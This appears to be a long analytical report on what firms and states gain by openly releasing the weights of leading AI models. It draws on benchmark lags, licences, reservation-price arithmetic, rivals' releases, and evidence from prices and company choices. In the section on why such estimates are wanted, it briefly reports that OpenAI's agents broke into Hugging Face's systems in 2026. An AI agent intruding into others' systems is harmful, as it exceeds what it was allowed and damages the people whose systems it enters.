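# Estimating what firms and states gain by openly releasing the weights of leading AI models

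## What open release is, and why its value to the releaser matters

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi, consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a program adjusts the weights using huge quantities of text until the model predicts text well. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026). Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run and alter the model, while others can use it only through someone who has them.

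A developer can keep a finished model's weights on its own servers and sell access through an app or an API, a paid connection that lets other software use a model running on someone else's computers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best GPT and Claude models closed in this way. The developer can also publish the weights for download, which is an open release. Other companies can then run the model themselves, and some of them, called hosting firms, sell access to it, often in competition with the developer.

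An open release gives away less than the common label "open source" suggests. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford University, told Krywko that an open-source model should come with enough code and information for outsiders to study how it was made, but that outsiders who have only the weights may not know the model's training data or history.

### Why nobody can recall a release

A developer that hosts its own model can monitor what customers do with it, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. Once it releases the weights, it can take down the download page or publish a better version, but it can't delete the copies on other people's machines. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, builds an economic model of release decisions around this difference. The developer also can't rely on the safeguards it trained into the model, since a skilled user can remove them. Meta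 gave its Muse Spark Open model extra safety training before publishing it in October 2026, because users would be running it without the filters that surround a hosted model. It still advises them to add their own guardrails.

So anyone who wants to prevent a release has to act before it happens. After that, paying the developer to withhold that model achieves nothing. The decision comes up again with each new model, though, and developers change their minds. Meta published the weights of its Llama models through 2025, kept Muse Spark closed when it launched in April 2026, and released an open version six months later.

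### Degrees of openness

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, define openness as the information, tools and rights that a developer gives people who build on its model, and treat it as a matter of degree. Good documentation makes a closed model somewhat more open, and downloadable weights make a model much more open. Firms often release some models openly and keep others closed. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models and charges customers to run them on its cloud service, but has offered others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API.

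Much of the difference between downloadable models comes from their licences. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence that lets anyone use, change and resell the work if they keep the legal notices. Meta wrote its own licence for Muse Spark Open, and Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, identifies four conditions in it. Products built on the model must display the words "Built with Muse". A company that deploys the model and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate agreement with Meta. Users must accept a policy on permitted uses. The terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it, so it is unclear whether a developer can safely train another model on text generated by Muse Spark Open.

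The revenue threshold matters most for an estimate of gain because it lets Meta offer a free download to almost everyone and still ask the largest hosting firms for a share of their income. Lambert reports that other prominent open developers, including Moonshot, now do something similar. He also expects many users to ignore Meta's terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. If he is right, the model is more open in practice than under its written terms, and Meta will collect less than those terms allow.

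A release can also be delayed. One policy Commey compares gives selected defenders, such as maintainers of widely used software, the model some months before the public gets it. An agreement not to release could cover a fixed period, and a developer would presumably ask less for a six-month delay than for a promise never to publish.

### The main actors

Most of the evidence on what open release is worth comes from six developers. Meta, the American owner of Facebook and Instagram, helped popularise open weights with Llama in 2023 and now publishes some models while keeping its strongest, Muse Wonder, closed. Mistral is a French start-up that announced Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 before publishing the weights. DeepSeek is a Chinese laboratory whose open model R1 drew worldwide attention in early 2025. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, makes the Kimi models and is younger and less well funded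 than the big American developers. Alibaba is a Chinese e-commerce and cloud-computing company whose Qwen models had more than 150,000 published derivatives in August 2026, according to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Z.ai, a Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.

The Chinese, US and French governments also have an interest in open release. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. The United States has restricted Chinese laboratories' access to advanced AI chips since 2022. Its voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of new models leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. France's interest comes from having its own developer, Mistral.

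### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open models since January had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a gap of about three months for October 2025. The same gap in points can correspond to different lengths of time. OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart.

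*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate. For each open model, Raschka counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when the open model's weights were released. The scores come from an index by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that keeps one scale over time. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open model on 3 December 2026, was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open model had been released. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, stood 177 days behind.

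Figures of this kind may make open models look better than they are, because developers can tune a model to well-known tests. In the LessWrong post *How far behind are open models*, the people who run WeirdML, a private benchmark, report that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. They also caution that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting firms, which may serve them in degraded form.

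Specialised tests also show longer lags. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed leaders in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the earlier GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, because it matched a closed model from February on narrow tasks and one from the previous November on longer simulated attacks. AISI's internal tests had shown earlier open models six to ten months behind, so by its account the gap had narrowed.

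The gap may be widening again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that tighter American rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) could push Chinese models as much as nine months back. That is a projection, and Raschka's December figure doesn't yet show it. A gap of three to four months on general tests and six or seven in cyber security looks like a fair summary for late 2026, with some chance that the true general gap is nearer six or seven months.

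### Why a leading model is a different case

How far a model trails the leaders affects what its developer gives up by publishing the weights. If the model is the best in the world, customers will pay for access they can't get elsewhere, and publishing the weights lets every hosting firm sell that access too. A model three months behind the leaders already competes with better closed products, so its developer has less to lose. This probably partly explains why OpenAI and Google publish weaker models and hold back their strongest. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and GPT-5 two days later. On Epoch AI's index, the open model scores about 141 and the closed one 150.

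A developer's gain also depends on how its model ranks among open models. Lambert estimates that without the American releases of mid-October 2026, more than 20 open models from Chinese companies would have been better than the best Western open model. A developer whose model ranks that far down adds little to what people can already download and can expect few of them to switch.

The gain from release may also change in steps as models become more capable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. The claim about R1 is surely too strong. But if something like it holds, estimates of the gain from releasing a model from 2024 or early 2025 will be a poor guide to the gain from releasing one now. Most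 of the detailed evidence concerns those older models. Estimates based on them could be too low or too high, because a more useful open model attracts more users, but its developer could also have charged more for it if it had stayed closed.

### Why anyone would want the estimate

Suppose that several developers agree to keep their leading models closed because they fear that criminals or hostile states would misuse them. The agreement does little if a capable developer outside it, a holdout, publishes a comparable model anyway. Commey's model shows how much one holdout can matter. He treats each route to a capability (a rival's release, theft, distillation and so on) as having an average rate per year, λ. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the average wait until an actor obtains the capability by any of them is

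expected wait = 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ).

Suppose, for illustration, that three developers each publish a suitable model about once a year, and that theft and distillation together supply one every five years. That is 3.2 models a year, so the average wait is just under four months. If one developer stops releasing, the wait grows to about five and a half months. If two stop, it is ten months, and if all three stop, it is five years. Nearly all of the delay comes when the last developer stops. Real developers' decisions are not independent, since the only one still publishing would attract the users the others had left, and its reason to continue would probably grow.

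A government could try to prohibit a holdout from releasing weights, but it cannot bind developers in another country, and a ban on using their models is hard to enforce once anyone can download them. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*, an opinion column about Kimi K3, calls the attempt futile. Another option is an inducement, which is anything offered to an actor in return for not releasing weights, such as money, chips, computing time or market access. The actor will accept only an offer worth more to it than the releaser's gain, which is what it gets from open release minus what it would get from its best alternative. This minimum is its reservation price. An offer below it will be refused, and one far above it wastes money and may tempt other developers to threaten releases they had not planned.

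Commey gives a reason to doubt that the payment would be worth making. Well-funded attackers may find substitutes for a withheld model sooner than ordinary defenders do, so withholding could delay the defenders more. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. The same article includes the objection that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because open weights also reach casual wrongdoers who would otherwise have no access. A buyer needs to judge whether withholding would reduce harm before deciding how much to pay, but that judgment affects the seller's price only to the extent that the seller cares about the harm.

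People claim several kinds of gain from open release. It may lower the price of something the developer buys, or weaken a rival that depends on selling access to models. It may bring in customers for the developer's own API, fees from large hosting firms, and investors. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Krywko that it also lets a company short of chips reach users through other firms' computers. Programmers who build on a model may come to depend on it and stay with its successors, and researchers may prefer to work where outsiders can see and use what they make. The claims for states are broader. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* suggests that the country whose models become developers' usual choice could shape the technical standards and commerce that grow up around them. Governments may also value the prestige, or not having to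 depend on another country's suppliers.

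## Defining the gain: release compared with the best alternative

A developer that agrees not to publish a model still has the model and can earn something from it in another way. The releaser's gain therefore counts only the difference:

releaser's gain = value of releasing − value of the best alternative.

Each value is what the decision-maker expects to receive over a stated period, minus what it expects to spend. Benefits other than money, such as reputation, count as the amount of money the decision-maker would accept instead. If the gain is negative, the developer will keep the model closed without being paid to.

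### Choosing the alternative

Developers have at least three alternatives to releasing a model's weights now. They can sell access only, as Meta did with Muse Spark for six months. They can keep the model closed for now and decide later whether to release it. They can also release a smaller model, as Meta did in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a version of Muse Spark with 30 billion weights, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*.

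Some invented figures, in millions of dollars, show how much the choice of alternative matters. Releasing a model now is worth 70 to its developer. Selling access only is worth 60 if customers like the service and 20 if they don't, which the developer thinks equally likely, so it is worth 40 on average. But a developer that waits six months before deciding will know whether customers like the service. If they do, it stays closed and makes 60, and if they don't, it releases late and makes 50 in all. Waiting is therefore worth 55 on average. Publishing a smaller model while selling access to the large one is worth 50.

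The best alternative here is to wait, so the gain from releasing now is 70 − 55 = 15. Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, includes the same option in a formal model of the decision. A firm that already has a finished AI model compares opening it with keeping it closed and being able to open it later. Being able to open it later has value because a release is permanent.

The promise a buyer asks for may rule out some of these alternatives and so raise the price. If the buyer asks only for a six-month delay, the developer can still wait and release, and will accept 15. If the buyer wants the developer never to publish this model but allows smaller ones, the best remaining alternative is worth 50 and the price is 20. If the buyer wants the developer to release no weights at all, only selling access remains, and the price is 30. Anyone who quotes a reservation price should also state what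 the promise forbids, since the same developer has three prices in this example.

### Choosing the period and the decision-maker

A developer that publishes weights usually loses sales early and collects most of the benefits later, so measuring the gain over a short period makes release look worse than it is. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, studied 95 open models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI offered between July 2023 and October 2025. They estimate that the short-run benefits of openness covered less than half of its immediate costs. An estimate limited to the first few months would show a loss on releases that these companies still chose to make.

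Suppose a release costs a developer 30 in the first year and brings in 20 in each of the next three. The developer is down 30 after one year but up 30 after four, or up about 12 if it discounts later income by 20 percent a year. The choice of period and discount rate can easily change the answer more than any fact about the model. Jamison and Yu put the time between major generations of models at roughly six to nine months, so a model's own earnings fade quickly, and most of the later benefit has to come through its successors. A sensible period is the life of the model plus one or two successors, with anything after the first year reported separately because it is the hardest part to check.

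The estimate should also cover the same period as the developer's promise. A developer that agrees to publish nothing for five years gives up perhaps ten releases, compared with one if it agrees to withhold a single model, and may also lose the users it would have carried from each model to the next.

The choice of decision-maker can matter as much. TechCentral.ie reports that Nebius, a Dutch company in which Meta has invested heavily, hosts Muse Spark Open. If the investment gives Meta a share of Nebius's profits, some of the hosting income is a gain to Meta as a company, though it wouldn't appear in the budget of Meta's AI team. Researchers may gain reputation from a release that brings shareholders nothing. Whoever makes the final decision may have other interests, and that person or group can change. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that Meta would let its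 independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models, according to The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*. An offer that satisfies Zuckerberg might then fail to satisfy the directors, or the reverse. A government is a separate decision-maker with its own gain, and may press a company to release even after a buyer has met the company's price.

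### Costs that cancel and costs that remain

A developer that would have trained its model anyway has no reason to demand its training costs back before it agrees to withhold the weights, because it pays those costs under every alternative. Suppose that the model in the example cost 50 to train. Releasing it would leave the developer with 70 − 50 = 20, and only selling access would leave it with 40 − 50 = −10. The difference is still 30, so the developer will refuse any offer below 30 to withhold the weights, even if it has no hope of recovering what it spent on training. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes that the developer has already paid to bring the model to its starting performance when it decides how open to make it.

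Training costs no longer cancel out if the developer would not have built the model without the prospect of releasing it. Before training, the developer in the example can also build nothing, which is worth 0, while training the model and keeping it closed is worth −10. The price of a promise not to release is therefore 20 − 0 = 20 if made before training, and 20 − (−10) = 30 if made afterward. If the developer has another good use for its computers and staff, the price before training is lower still.

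Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that run AI models, is a likely case. The Decoder's *Nvidia steps into the open-source AI gap* reports that Nvidia told the US Securities and Exchange Commission it would spend $26 billion over five years on open models, and describes the models partly as a way to keep developers on Nvidia's hardware. If Nvidia promised to publish none of them, it would lose some chip sales but have much less reason to spend the $26 billion. An estimate of its gain from release has to count both the added chip sales and the added spending.

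Some costs differ between an open and a closed model whatever the timing, and these stay in the calculation. Qiu and colleagues write the developer's cost as

cost = α₀ω + cα₁(1 − ω) + p,

where ω is the degree of openness, from 0 to 1. The term α₀ω is the work of documenting the model and managing its safety risks for release, which grows with openness and with the model's performance, α₀. The term cα₁(1 − ω) is the expense of running the model for customers, where α₁ is its performance after another firm has adapted it. This expense shrinks as the model becomes more open, because users run it themselves. The last term, p, is the cost of regulation, which a developer pays only if its model falls short of the regulator's definition of open. A fully open model costs its developer α₀, and a nearly closed one costs about cα₁ + p. Release is therefore cheaper when running costs and regulatory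 costs together exceed the extra work. The letters stand for abstract quantities, so the formula is useful as a checklist and not as a source of dollar figures.

For leading models the regulatory saving is probably small. TechCentral.ie reports that the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from certain documentation duties, but not models that regulators consider a systemic risk, and the most capable models are the most likely to fall in that group. Qiu and colleagues add that the Act denies the exemption to open models that their developers charge for, which may exclude licences like Meta's that require large hosting firms to make a separate deal. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, but this applies to closed models too, so the estimate should include only the additional legal risk of releasing. If a developer sees an extra 2 percent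 chance of a $500 million judgment because strangers can misuse a model it cannot withdraw, the value of releasing falls by $10 million.

An estimator can easily count lost sales twice. Suppose a developer expects to earn 40 by selling access to a closed model. The value of the alternative already includes that 40. If the estimator also subtracts lost sales of 40 as a cost of releasing, a real gain of 30 will appear as a loss of 10.

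### Users' gains and harms to others

Open release can save users enormous amounts, as its advocates often point out, without giving the releaser anything. The clearest example comes from ordinary open-source software.

In a January 2024 working paper, Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of open-source software. According to The Stack, they identified the packages firms rely on by using a Linux Foundation census of the open-source packages inside companies' products and scans of nearly nine million websites. They then counted the lines of code in each package and used COCOMO II, a standard formula, to convert them into hours of work. According to The Decoder, they estimated that rewriting all the widely used packages once would cost $4.15 billion. If every company that uses a package had to write its own version, the cost would be $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000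 times as much.

The larger figure is uncertain even as a measure of users' gains. *The Supply and Demand Side Economic Value of Open Source Software* (2024) gives its range as $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion. Worldwide software spending was about $3.4 trillion in 2020, according to The Decoder, and it is hard to believe that companies would have spent more than twice that sum writing the same packages over and over. Many would have bought a commercial product, shared the work or done without. In *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”* (2024), Whitacre, who then worked for the software company Sentry, calls the paper fundamentally flawed and notes that its sponsor, the Linux Foundation, promotes open-source software. However, the figure also leaves out operating systems, a large category, which lowers the estimate.

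This uncertainty matters little for the releaser's gain, because both figures measure what users would otherwise have to spend. About 3,000 programmers produce 96 percent of the $8.8 trillion. One percent of their share would come to about $28 million each, and few of them can have earned close to that. They also could not have collected the trillions by charging for their work, because many users would have refused to pay and rivals would have offered substitutes. Ann Schlemmer, the chief executive of Percona, which supports users of open-source databases, told The Stack that it was wrong to read the $8.8 trillion as money the programmers had given away.

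The same distinction applies to AI models. Nagle and Daniel Yue of the Georgia Institute of Technology estimate that users could save about $25 billion a year by moving work to cheaper open models wherever those models are suitable, according to MIT Sloan. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) presents this as value that organisations forgo. The saving would go to users and come largely out of the income of companies that sell closed models. Meta or DeepSeek would benefit only if those users also bought something from it, stayed with its later models, or left a rival that it wanted to weaken.

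Harm to others likewise lowers the developer's price only if the developer cares about the victims or expects to pay for some of the damage. The buyer still has to count that harm, along with what users lose. If the price is $30 million, the harm avoided is $100 million and users lose $80 million in savings, the buyer pays $30 million for a net benefit to others of $20 million. If a government is making the decision, savings to its own country's users count as part of its gain.

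### How rivals' releases change the gain

A developer's release is worth more if nobody else offers a comparable open model. Its closed model is also worth more in that case, since customers can't get something similar for free. Whether a rival's release raises or lowers the gain depends on which of the two values it reduces more. Suppose that the promise rules out any release of weights, so that the only alternative is to stay closed:

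| | Value of releasing | Value of staying closed | Gain from release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival releases | 70 | 40 | 30 |
| A rival has released | 45 | 30 | 15 |

In this invented example, the rival takes many of the programmers who would have built on the developer's model, which lowers the value of releasing by 25. The rival also takes some paying customers, which lowers the value of staying closed by only 10. The gain from releasing therefore shrinks by 15.

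If a pact then stops everyone else from releasing, the last holdout moves from the lower row to the upper one, and its price doubles from 15 to 30. The same happens to the pact's members, since a developer that signed for 15 while rivals were still releasing could make 30 by leaving once they have stopped. A buyer should therefore expect to pay about 90 in all to hold three such developers to a pact, rather than the 45 that their prices before the pact add up to.

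Rivals may also react to the developer's choice. Suppose a rival will publish its own model only if the developer doesn't release. Releasing is then worth 70 and staying closed only 30, so the developer will ask for 40 to stay closed. A guarantee that the rival won't release either would lower this to 30. An agreement that binds each developer only while the others comply can therefore be cheaper than separate deals.

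Jamison and Yu's model shows the same pattern as the table in most cases. In the model, the number of users a developer gains from slightly more openness is proportional to s(1 − s), where s is the share of programmers who already choose its AI model. At a 20 percent share, s(1 − s) is 0.16. If rivals become more open and cut the share to 10 percent, it falls to 0.09, so extra openness attracts a little over half as many users as before. This result comes from the demand equation Jamison and Yu chose, which economists often use because it is convenient, and their data don't test it separately.

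In Habibi's model, by contrast, a better open rival raises the gain from release, because it lowers the value of the closed model and leaves the value of the open one alone. Suppose a developer without rivals would make 70 by releasing and 60 by staying closed, and a rival's release cuts these to 65 and 30. The gain from release rises from 10 to 35. A pact that stops the rivals from releasing would then lower the payment needed to keep the last holdout closed from 35 to 10, since it could sell access at a good price with no free competitor. Habibi's data fit this account, as companies were less likely to release a model when it had a larger lead over its rivals. Large technology companies were more likely to release, and they usually have other products that a cheap model can help to sell, so they depend less on offering the only open one.

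Which case applies probably depends on how the developer's model compares with the best closed ones. A company three months behind OpenAI and Anthropic can't charge much for access even if every other open model disappears. Stopping its open rivals would mostly raise the value of its own release, as in the table, so its price for staying closed would go up. DeepSeek and Z.ai look closer to this case. A company with a model near the front and a large business selling access has more to gain from staying closed once free competitors are gone, so its price might fall. A buyer who applies the table to every developer could overpay the strongest ones.

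Future rivals also affect the decision. Xu and colleagues model a developer that expects a competitor in the next period and a customer that adapts the developer's model for its own product. Published tools and instructions make the developer's model easier to adapt, but they also make it easier for the customer to switch to the competitor later. If the customer learns little that is specific to the developer's model, the developer does best by being fully open, charging a high fee and letting the customer leave. If the customer learns enough that the developer has a chance of keeping its business, the developer holds information back. If the customer learns a great deal, the developer lowers its fee and opens up again, though not fully. An estimator who treats the choice as simply open or closed would miss the partly open alternatives, which may be the best available.

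### What each kind of evidence can show

Company accounts are the best evidence of how much money a release brings in, because auditors check them and managers of listed companies can face legal penalties for false figures. They can record sales of access, fees from hosting firms and spending on research. But they don't show what the company would have earned with the same model closed, and they put no value on gains such as easier recruitment. A company that changes course can provide a rough comparison. Meta sold access to Muse Spark before it published an open version, so a drop in those sales afterwards would suggest how much the release cost it, if Meta reported them separately and customers weren't leaving anyway for newer models.

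The next kind of evidence is choices that require the chooser to give something up. These show whether the chooser expects the whole gain, including the parts without a price, to be positive or negative. When Meta publishes Muse Spark Open and withholds Muse Wonder, it shows that it expects to gain from releasing the weaker model and lose from releasing the stronger one. Paying Meta to withhold Muse Wonder today would therefore waste money. Choices reflect the chooser's beliefs, which may be wrong, but a reservation price depends on the same beliefs. A developer that overestimates the benefits of release will also ask for too much money to give it up.

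A choice to release a model usually establishes only a minimum for the expected gain. A company that spends $5 million on extra safety work so that it can release a model must expect to gain at least $5 million from the release, and perhaps far more. Nvidia's $26 billion is neither its gain from release nor a minimum for it, because the sum is a plan that Nvidia can cut, it pays for building models as well as releasing them, and Nvidia can use the models itself.

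Jamison and Yu try to get from choices to amounts. They score each model's openness on six points (its weights, licence, training data and design, and how freely others can adapt and run it) and measure its popularity by how many developers build on it each month. They then assume that each owner picked the degree of openness that suited it best. At that point a little more openness would bring exactly as much as it costs:

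short-run benefit + long-run benefit = cost.

They estimate the cost, find that the short-run benefit is small, and conclude that the owners must expect a large long-run benefit. Among the owners, only Alibaba has a short-run benefit clearly above zero, from its Qwen models. DeepSeek's could be negative or more than twice as large as Alibaba's.

The method has serious weaknesses. To calculate the cost, Jamison and Yu assume that each extra developer is worth 2.5 units to the owner in the short run. When they use that cost to estimate the same quantity, they get about 0.03, roughly eighty times less. They acknowledge that using the lower figure in the calculation gives unstable results. The units have no fixed value in dollars. The sample also contains only open models, so the estimate compares more openness with less and leaves out the choice between publishing weights and selling access.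 The paper gives some support to the view that developers release for later benefits, but it does not provide a usable price.

Share prices rank third. In principle, the change in a company's market value when it announces a release is investors' estimate of what the release adds to all its future profits. In practice, other news moves the price on the same day, and investors may have already expected the release. The Standard reports that Meta's shares rose 1 percent in early trading on the day it released Muse Glimmer. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that would be $15 billion, an implausibly large value for a model small enough to run on a Mac, and shares often move by 1 percent for no clear reason. Prices can also reflect a release's effect on companies other than the one that made it. The Decoder recalls that DeepSeek's January 2025 release caused turmoil in the stock market, but DeepSeek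 had no listed shares. Market reactions are useful when an estimator can average over many releases, or when one reaction is far larger than the normal daily movements of the company's shares.

Stated reasons for release help in deciding which gains to look for, but they are the weakest evidence of how large those gains are. They are easy to give and often serve some other purpose. When Zuckerberg released Muse Glimmer, he argued that the United States needed to lower the barriers facing its open-model developers, including restrictions on training data, so he had reason to stress the national benefit. A company that hopes for payment has reason to exaggerate what it would give up. Reasons also go out of date. Jamison and Yu quote Meta's explanation from 2024 that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model". If that was true, selling access was worth almost nothing to Meta as an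 alternative, and its gain from releasing Llama was nearly the whole value of the release. Once Meta began selling access to Muse Spark, that explanation no longer described what it gave up by releasing a model.

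## Making rivals' products cheaper

A company can profit from giving something away if that makes people buy more of what it sells. Economists call products that people use together, such as cars and petrol, complements. When one gets cheaper, demand for the other rises. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), Fog Creek Software co-founder Joel Spolsky used this idea to explain why large companies were paying programmers to write free software. He observed that smart companies try to turn their products' complements into commodities, goods that many competing sellers offer in nearly identical form. Competition then pushes the price of the complement down toward the cost of making it.

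In one of his examples, Microsoft licensed an operating system to IBM but kept the right to sell it to other computer makers. Competition among those companies made computers cheaper, so more people bought them, and every buyer needed an operating system.

Two of his other examples show how the strategy can fail. Netscape gave away its web browser to help sell its server software, but the server business did badly and was later abandoned. Microsoft built its Xbox console from ordinary PC parts, expecting competition to make them cheaper every year. But competition had already squeezed those prices, so the cost of an Xbox fell more slowly than Microsoft had hoped. An AI developer that publishes a model to bring prices down can run into the same problem if other open models have already lowered them.

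### How cheaper models could pay

A company that buys a lot of AI gains from a lower price directly. Suppose that a firm spends $2 billion a year on other companies' models. It publishes a model of its own, hosting firms sell access to it cheaply, and the firm's bill for the same work falls by 10 percent. It saves $200 million a year. But the release deserves credit only for the time until somebody else would have published a comparable model:

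saving from the release = yearly spending × price cut × years until a comparable open model would have appeared anyway.

| What other developers do | Saving from the release |
|---|---|
| None would publish a comparable model | $200 million a year |
| Three others each publish one about once a year | about $67 million (four months' worth) |
| Somebody has already published one | almost nothing |

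The figures are invented, but the pattern should hold for any real firm. The saving is the same whoever publishes, so a firm that expects a rival's release in a few months can wait and get most of the benefit without publishing its own model. If a pact stops its rivals from publishing, the firm has to publish its own model to get the lower price, so its reservation price rises.

A firm that has built a good model can also use it privately. If it could move all $2 billion of work to its own model, it would save the money whether or not it published the weights. The gain from release is then only the savings on whatever it still buys from others, plus any improvements outsiders make to the model or the software that runs it.

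Cheap open models can also protect a buyer from a supplier who could dictate terms. Spolsky thinks AOL Time Warner kept funding a free browser, even though Microsoft's was already free, because a Microsoft monopoly could have raised the cost of using the web in other ways. The gain works like insurance. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that one or two AI companies end up in control and charge a firm an extra $1 billion, the expected loss is $50 million a year. A release that lowers the chance to 4 percent is worth about $10 million a year, or somewhat more to a cautious firm. Owning a good model provides most of this protection, even if the firm keeps it closed.

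The last possible gain comes from weakening rivals. It is easy to overestimate because the releaser does not automatically gain what rivals lose. Suppose a release costs rivals $500 million in profit, half of which they would have spent on products that compete with the releaser's. If each dollar of that spending would have reduced the releaser's profit by 20 cents, the releaser gains $50 million, a tenth of what the rivals lost. The release may also help new competitors who couldn't have built a model themselves, which would reduce the gain further.

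### What open models have done to prices

Open models are much cheaper to use than closed ones. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) compared the prices of open and closed models on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers send requests to hundreds of models. They compared models with the same score on a capability index and allowed for differences such as how much text each model can read at once. They estimate that openness lowers the logarithm of price by about 2, so an open model costs about 87 percent less than a comparable closed one (e⁻² ≈ 0.135). Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, also used OpenRouter data but gave heavily used models more weight, and found a gap of 84 percent.

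A single 2026 test suggests that large savings are also available near the frontier. Bloomberg and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build a website for an imaginary coffee business, according to DSHR's Blog (2026). The two best results came from Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5, which cost $48.99, and Moonshot's open Kimi K3, which cost $11.99, about 76 percent less.

These gaps don't show that open releases force sellers of closed models to cut their prices. Demirer and colleagues found that most closed models never changed from their launch price, and that new versions often launched at about the same price as old ones. In an average week, sellers changed the price on 10.5 percent of open-model usage but only 0.9 percent of closed-model usage. An economic model in Toulouse School of Economics' *How should AI be priced?* predicts a partial response, in which a closed seller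 lowers prices for customers who value the service moderately and might leave, while those who value it most stay with premium models. Public price lists would miss some of these cuts because they don't show private discounts.

Prices have also fallen relative to what models can do. After two years, the cheapest model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, cost about a thousand times less. Some of that fall came from better chips and software and from competition among the closed sellers, so it can't all be due to open releases, let alone to one developer's.

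If the prices of closed models barely respond, a firm saves money mainly by moving work to open models. It has to move about 11.5 percent of its spending to a model that costs 87 percent less to cut its bill by 10 percent. Many customers haven't moved. Nagle and Yue found that between May and September 2025, open models handled about 21 percent of the text that passed through OpenRouter and brought in about 4 percent of the revenue. In one September week, Anthropic's models took in $2.7 million there and DeepSeek's took in $76,000.

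Demirer and colleagues report a less steady pattern from the same marketplace. In their data, open models' share of usage rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December after xAI released a popular closed model for programmers. But they write in their introduction that the share stayed below 30 percent throughout, so the August peak is doubtful.

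The share has probably risen a lot since. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* puts it at 69 percent in a later snapshot. That figure deserves some caution because it comes from an undated post by Tunguz, an investor, on his own blog. But it is plausible, because open models in 2026 can do more of the work that people pay for, and Reuters reports that businesses have grown wary of rising AI bills.

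OpenRouter is also an unusual sample of the market. It handles just under 1 percent of the market, and its customers chose a service that makes switching models easy, so they probably use open models more than other buyers do. But its records leave out people who run open models on their own computers.

Nagle and Yue also calculated what open models already save their users. If everyone who used an open model in 2025 had bought a closed one instead, they would have paid between $350 million and $1.23 billion more in total. This is far less than the roughly $25 billion in savings that users passed up, but it is more relevant here because it measures savings that users actually made.

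The realised saving can serve as a rough check on the invented firm. Nagle and Yue's preferred estimate of the market in 2025 is $35.1 billion, so a firm that spends $2 billion accounts for about 6 percent. Its share of the realised saving from all open models together would be between $20 million and $70 million, so a $200 million saving from a single release looks optimistic by 2025 standards. The check leaves out any pressure on the prices of closed models and all growth since 2025. A large buyer's saving today could therefore be several times higher, though one developer's release would still account for only part of it.

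Buyers may stay with closed models because switching takes work, because they trust a familiar supplier or because they are suspicious of foreign models. Nagle and Yue could not tell how much each reason matters. Their $25 billion estimate is based only on prices and test scores, so it leaves out the effort of switching. Spolsky ran into a small version of this problem in 2002, when he kept his old browser because he was used to one keyboard shortcut, even though the free Mozilla browser had every feature he wanted.

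### Meta's reasons for releasing Llama

Meta has made the fullest public case for release as a way of controlling its costs and suppliers. In a July 2024 letter titled "Open Source Is the Path Forward", Mark Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem" (Goldman 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*). His grievance was that Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose app stores Apple and Google control. He added that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue the way it would for companies that sell access to their models. On Meta's earnings call that month, he predicted that open AI would become the industry standard, as the free operating system Linux had.

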